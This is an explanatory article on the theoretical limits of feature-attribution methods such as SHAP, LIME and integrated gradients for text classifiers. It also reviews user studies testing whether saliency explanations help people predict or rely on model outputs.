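The theorem requires the models considered to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The feature must also be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user asks about. The numbers in a word embedding can meet these conditions, but a feature that marks a word as present or absent takes only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values based on deleting words.

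Shapley values are similarly ambiguous, though, because they don't show on their own how much a model depends on a single word. In "dull and tedious film", the Shapley values of the two adjectives were 0.27 and 0.28, but deleting one adjective lowered the model's confidence by only 0.02 or 0.03. Another model could have a confidence of 0.95 for the full text, 0.68 without "dull", 0.67 without "tedious" and 0.40 without either. Its Shapley values would also be 0.27 and 0.28, but deleting one adjective would lower its confidence by 0.27 or 0.28.

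A worst case over all possible models may not be typical of the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, though none on text. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

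*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Its proof starts from the fact that different models can fit the same data about equally well. If "dull" and "tedious" nearly always appear together, for example, one good model may rely on "dull" and another on "tedious", and then no single ranking can be faithful to both. The result matters less to a developer who wants to explain only one model.

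### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first decide exactly what they want to know, and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, a user can try n random values near the current one and see whether the output ever changes by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and for a single feature it detects a real reaction with a probability of at least

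1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the size of the range and L is the most the output can change per unit of the feature. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The cost grows quickly when features can act together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for 90%.

Leave-one-out fits this approach because it measures how far the model's confidence falls when a given word is deleted. Its scores don't add up to a fixed total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The failures on hybrid documents came from using these scores to decide which words support the label at all, which is a different question. A developer who suspects that a newsgroup classifier relies on message headers can test this without a heatmap, by deleting the headers from a few hundred posts and counting the changed predictions.

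## Testing whether explanations help people

A developer can test whether a classifier relies on message headers by deleting them, but has to suspect the headers first. Heatmaps are supposed to help people who don't yet know what to suspect. Comparing heatmaps with human rationales can't show whether they help, because a plausible heatmap can hide a fault that an odd-looking one would expose.

Researchers test whether explanations help people by comparing how well they do a task with and without them. In a simulation test, people predict what the model will do. In a decision study, they do the same task as the model, with its help.

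### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One model sorted excerpts from film reviews into positive and negative, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. There were two kinds of test:

- Forward simulation: participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again, now with explanations, and repeated the predictions.
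- Counterfactual simulation: participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, and predicted the output for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

In the forward test, the model was wrong on half the inputs, so participants who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on personal data across both tests. The table shows how many percentage points they gained, with 95% margins of error.

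| Explanation | Film reviews | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 (± 9.6) | 11.3 (± 8.8) |
| Anchors | 1.7 (± 9.4) | 5.0 (± 8.6) |
| A similar known case | 3.7 (± 9.7) | 1.7 (± 10.1) |
| Step-by-step changes that reverse the prediction | −1.9 (± 13.3) | 5.3 (± 10.1) |
| All four together | 3.8 (± 11.1) | 0.3 (± 10.3) |

No explanation clearly helped with text. The margins of error are wide enough that LIME could have raised accuracy by ten points or lowered it by almost nine. LIME's gain on personal data is the only significant result in the table (p = 0.014), but ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 13% of the time. Participants who saw LIME together with the other explanations also gained almost nothing.

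One review shows how an explanation can fail. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, but it labelled an edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. LIME's explanation gave each of the three replaced words a weight below 0.04, so participants had no reason to expect the change. LIME estimates what happens when words are removed, so even a perfect estimate would not show how the model reacts to a new word like "devoid".

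Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction. On reviews, LIME got the highest average rating (4.8), although it raised participants' accuracy by only one point. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated explanations higher. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points.

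### How a highlight can give away the answer

In the forward test, participants never saw explanations for the texts whose labels they had to predict, since an explanation can reveal the label. LIME's explanations do this by including the predicted probability, and heatmaps do it when they use one colour for positive words and another for negative ones. Even a heatmap with a single colour can reveal the label. If a method coloured the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, people who noticed the pattern could predict every label without learning which words the model uses.

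Hiding explanations during the test prevents this, but it also makes participants rely on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the explained examples.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by giving participants one test review after every two practice reviews. The models in the study classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People do this little better than chance, so participants had few expectations of their own to confuse with the model's behaviour. The 173 crowd workers first guessed the model's label for each review. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence, ideally enough to change the label, without altering the experience the review described. During practice they saw highlights that updated as they typed, but during the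 test they saw only the label and the confidence.

The table shows results for a BERT model. The last two rows use a linear model, with one weight per word, that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT.

| Help during practice | Labels guessed correctly (%) | Labels changed in practice (%) | Labels changed in the test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
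| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Highlights from the linear model | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus the top 20 words for each label | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the test, where only the group with the word lists changed significantly more labels than the control group. The lists may have worked better because they describe the model's general behaviour, which carries over to a new review. They also include words people could add, while a heatmap can only colour words already in the review.

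Participants paid attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the 20% of words that LIME scored highest. But edits to those words lowered the model's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients.

A faithful explanation was not enough on its own either. Arora and colleagues also tested a logistic regression model, whose weights describe it exactly. Seeing the weights raised the share of labels changed during practice from 8.2% to 36.7%, but made no significant difference to the guesses or to the share of labels changed in the test.

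### Deciding with the model's help

Many users can already see a model's output, so they need to decide whether to accept it rather than predict it. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had crowd workers sort reviews from the same collection into genuine and deceptive. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The model was a linear classifier with 87% accuracy.

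| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| The model's label | 61.9 |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| The label and a heatmap | 72.5 |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

A heatmap without the label improved accuracy only slightly. It used a single colour to avoid revealing the label, so participants could not tell which kind of review a word pointed to. Adding a heatmap to the label raised accuracy by more than ten points.

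But this gain doesn't show that participants got better at recognising deceptive reviews. The model was far more accurate than they were, so anything that made them follow it more often would raise their accuracy. Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of reviews on which participants gave the model's label. If participants follow the model on a share t of reviews, regardless of whether it is right, their expected accuracy is

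0.87t + 0.13(1 − t).

Participants who saw the label and heatmap followed the model 78.7% of the time, which gives an expected accuracy of 71.2%. Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so following the model more often accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

Colouring random words also raised trust significantly, to 73.4%. Lai and Tan take the remaining gap of about five points as a sign that people got useful information from the real heatmap. Sensible-looking highlights may also be more persuasive. In every condition, participants followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, but this difference was significant with the random heatmap and not with the real one.

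### When people and the model are equally good

Testing whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes requires a task on which blindly following the model is a poor strategy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list eight earlier studies in which explanations helped people but the model would have done better alone. Their own experiments, with 1,626 participants, used three tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Two used reviews of beers and books, with LIME highlights. The third used logic questions from a law school admission test, with explanations written by an expert.

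On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the model 84%. People who saw the model's label and confidence reached 89%. Adding highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). On the other two tasks, explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the label and confidence alone.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The evidence for the harmful effect is limited, because the model was wrong on only 8 of the 50 beer reviews. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its errors there were so obvious that people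 learned to rely on it less.

They also tried adaptive explanations, which highlight evidence for both labels when the model's confidence is low. These made people less likely to accept doubtful predictions, but people still had to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, and their decisions didn't significantly improve.

In one version of the adaptive explanations, a researcher, rather than LIME, chose the phrases to highlight as evidence for each label, so the highlights were plausible by design. They did not lead to significantly better decisions than LIME's highlights. But on the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the researcher's highlights found the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. Plausible highlights may therefore lead more people to find a system useful without making their decisions more accurate.

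### Misreading the colours

An explanation can also fail because people misread it. In the main experiment of *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, 50 crowd workers rated how important one word in each of 150 short reviews had been to a model. The colours used to show importance were random, so the words themselves gave no information about how important they were to the model.

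Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But several other factors also mattered:

- Word length: ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area.
- Sentence length: words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Order of the reviews: ratings rose over the course of the session.
- Sentiment: strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly reported what they themselves considered important.

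One participant rated a full stop only 3 out of 7, although the heatmap coloured it red, and commented that they didn't see why it would matter. If a model did rely on full stops, this reader would discount correct evidence.

The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and scores from integrated gradients. Apart from colour, only word length had a significant effect in all three studies. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German study.

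To correct these distortions, the researchers tried two changes to the display. The first was to adjust each word's colour to offset how much readers were estimated to over- or underrate it, which reduced the drift over the session. The second was to replace the colours with bar charts, which removed the effect of word length. Neither change targets readers' tendency to go by their own opinion rather than by what the model did.

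Neighbouring words also distort how people read these explanations. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, analysed ratings from 100 people who saw coloured Wikipedia sentences. With random colours, a strongly coloured word made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and less important if they were unrelated. With SHAP scores the pattern was different, and the word on the right influenced ratings within a phrase. The exact effect is hard to predict, but people don't read each word's colour separately, even though the scores are meant to be read that way.

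### Turning attributions into sentences

Written explanations avoid the problems of colour. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model writes an explanation from the image of a heatmap and a list of the highest-scoring words. However, better wording doesn't make poor scores more accurate. Sun finds that integrated gradients and attention are of little use for showing which parts of a context a language model relied on. A method that traces an internal signal back to the input words did better.

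*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared verbalized attributions with models' own stated reasons. In this simulation test, a language model, GPT-5-mini, took the place of a human user. It received a passage, a question and another model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a second question about the passage. The 1,204 question pairs came from SQuAD 2.0. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation of the first answer added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

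| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording that quotes the top-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Fixed wording that quotes the top-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attributions rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own reason, written after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own reasoning, written before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

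Single words did not help GPT-5-mini, while whole sentences helped considerably. Fluent rewriting added little. Reasons the models gave after answering were less useful than quoted sentences, but reasoning written before the answer was the most useful explanation.

This reasoning may contain more information about the passage than about the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The reasoning can also reveal the answer to the second question. In one example, that question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already states that the passage doesn't mention such an office.

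In a second test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate the answers, with or without explanations. The quoted sentences did less well in this test, and only the step-by-step reasoning consistently helped.

Language models cost less than human participants, but they may already be able to do the task without explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict a classifier's labels in a test where always giving the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the models scored over 70% from the task description and label names alone, which means they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Explanations, including LIME scores, added little for three of the four language models and did not help the fourth.

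Replacing the label names with "Class 0" and "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that only showed which real label each code stood for, such as "surgeon" for "Class 0". It gave the language model no information about how the classifier worked, yet it scored higher than every real method in the comparison. Those methods all explained predictions through concepts instead of word scores.
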